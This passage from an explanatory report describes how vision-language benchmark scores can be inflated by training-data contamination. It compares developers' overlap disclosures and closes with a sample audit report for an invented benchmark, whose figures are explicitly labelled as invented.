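New benchmarks can be contaminated from the start if their makers reuse older datasets. In *Building and better understanding vision-language models*, Laurençon, Marafioti and colleagues (2024) found that at least 6.6% of the questions in MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with pictures, use images from the training splits of datasets that developers often use for fine-tuning. For at least 2.2% of the questions, the training data contain both the image and an identical or very similar question. Because these figures are minimums, they don't set an upper limit on how much contamination could have raised a score.

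Familiarity with a benchmark's question types can also help a model. About 6% of MathVista's questions ask for the age gap between two people in a picture, and a dataset called KVQA contains many questions of the same form. A model fine-tuned on KVQA has an advantage on these questions even if it never saw the test pictures, so removing copies of test items from the training data won't remove the advantage. Laurençon and colleagues advise developers not to fine-tune on images from any benchmark they report.

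Practice with a benchmark's format also affects scores. On VQAv2, which expects answers of one or two words, a three-billion-parameter model fine-tuned partly on the benchmark's training split scored 82.0, while GPT-4V scored 77.2. In *LMMs-Eval*, Zhang and colleagues found that more than 20% of VQAv2, ChartQA, COCO and GQA overlapped with LLaVA's training data, which include the training splits of all four. Their image check can count two pictures as overlapping when only about a quarter of their content matches, so some of the overlap is probably between pictures that are merely similar.

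### What developers disclose

Recent disclosures differ in what they compare and how they handle matches. One of the shortest is in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025), which compares image hashes from its training set with those of ten benchmarks.

| Source | Benchmarks checked | Overlap found | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiedmann and colleagues | 66 | 1.02% of training images | published with the flagged images |
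| *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* | 10 | 0% | none |
| *20/20 Vision Language Models* | 62 | 0.19% of training documents | removed |
| *K2-Horizon* | 208 | at most 0.026% of documents in any data source | removed for 18 benchmarks |

The 0% result in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* doesn't justify its conclusion that there is no risk of contamination. Image hashes can miss altered copies, and a search of the new training data can't show what the underlying model had already learned.

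The percentage of training images that overlap with benchmarks is also a poor measure of how much of a benchmark leaked, because it depends on how many other images the training set contains. FineVision has the lowest overlap rate of the four collections that Wiedmann and colleagues compared, but its 1.02% amounts to about 176,000 of 17.3 million images. Cambrian-7M, the next largest, has 5.4 million images, so even at the highest reported rate of 3.05% it would have about 165,000 flagged images. To judge a benchmark score, readers need the share of test items with a copy in the training data.

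A breakdown by benchmark is more useful because readers can at least see which scores deserve a closer look. In *20/20 Vision Language Models*, VQAv2, MathVista and OCR-VQA (a test about text on book covers) account for most of the removed data.

An older paper, *Flamingo* (2022), gives details that many short disclosures lack. It names the two image-caption collections that its developers filtered and the six benchmarks they filtered against. They left a third collection, made up of whole web pages, unfiltered because they expected few test images in it. When they checked, they found 1,314 possible duplicates among 185 million images. They also explain why they considered three other benchmarks safe. For TextVQA, the reason was that its pictures come from OpenImages. That reason now looks weak, since Ramos and colleagues later flagged more than a tenth of OpenImages' test images in LAION-400M.

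Results at several thresholds help, but the matches still need to be inspected. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* repeats its image search at thresholds that would flag between 0.1% and 10% of the comparisons in its baseline. The match rate for SLAKE stayed far above that for PathVQA, the control, at every threshold, but inspection of the matches at the main threshold found at most one real copy.

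If developers disclose neither their data nor an overlap check, an auditor should record the overlap as "not searched" rather than as 0%. The auditor can list the result of a proxy search beside that entry, labeled with the proxy's name.

### A report for an invented benchmark

The following example, with invented figures, shows what an auditor might publish. The benchmark has 2,000 Flickr photographs, each with an annotator's caption and a question with four possible answers. The model is generative, and its image encoder was trained on LAION-400M.

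| Entry | Result |
|---|---|
| Corpus and version | LAION-400M, 2021 release; the 380 million pairs in the developers' download log |
| Share searchable | all 380 million pairs, including stored images; none of the undisclosed fine-tuning data or language-model text |
| Text normalisation | lower case, no punctuation, single spaces, one Unicode form |
| Caption thresholds | exact match; edit ratio of at least 0.8 |
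| Caption match rate | exact: 4 items (0.2%); fuzzy, including exact: 30 items (1.5%) |
| Inspected caption matches | all 30; 2 show the test photograph (precision 7%) |
| Image thresholds | cosine similarity of CLIP embeddings of at least 0.98 and 0.95 |
| Image match rate | 52 items (2.6%) at 0.98; 160 items (8.0%) at 0.95 |
| Control images | 17 of 500 newer photographs flagged at 0.95 (3.4%) |
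| Inspected image matches | at 0.98, 49 of 52 are copies (precision 94%); at 0.95, 96 of 160 (60%) |
| Inspected items without an image match | 300 of 1,840; 3 have a copy (1.0%) |
| Copies with text that gives the answer | 31 of the 99 items with a confirmed copy |
| Estimated image exposure | 5.7% (95% interval 5.1% to 7.5%) |
| Score on all items | 71.0% (1,420 of 2,000) |
| Score without the 99 confirmed items | 70.4% (1,339 of 1,901) |
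| Worst-case inflation from the searched corpus | 6.6 points |

The interval reflects only the uncertainty about the 1,840 unflagged items, because the auditor inspected every flagged one. Its upper limit is about 149 contaminated items, 50 more than the auditor confirmed. The model answered 81 of the 99 confirmed items correctly. If it also answered the other 50 correctly, and would have got all 131 wrong without contamination, the inflation would be $(81+50)/2{,}000$, or 6.6 points. The fine-tuning data could add to this, but the auditor can't say by how much until the developers disclose that data.
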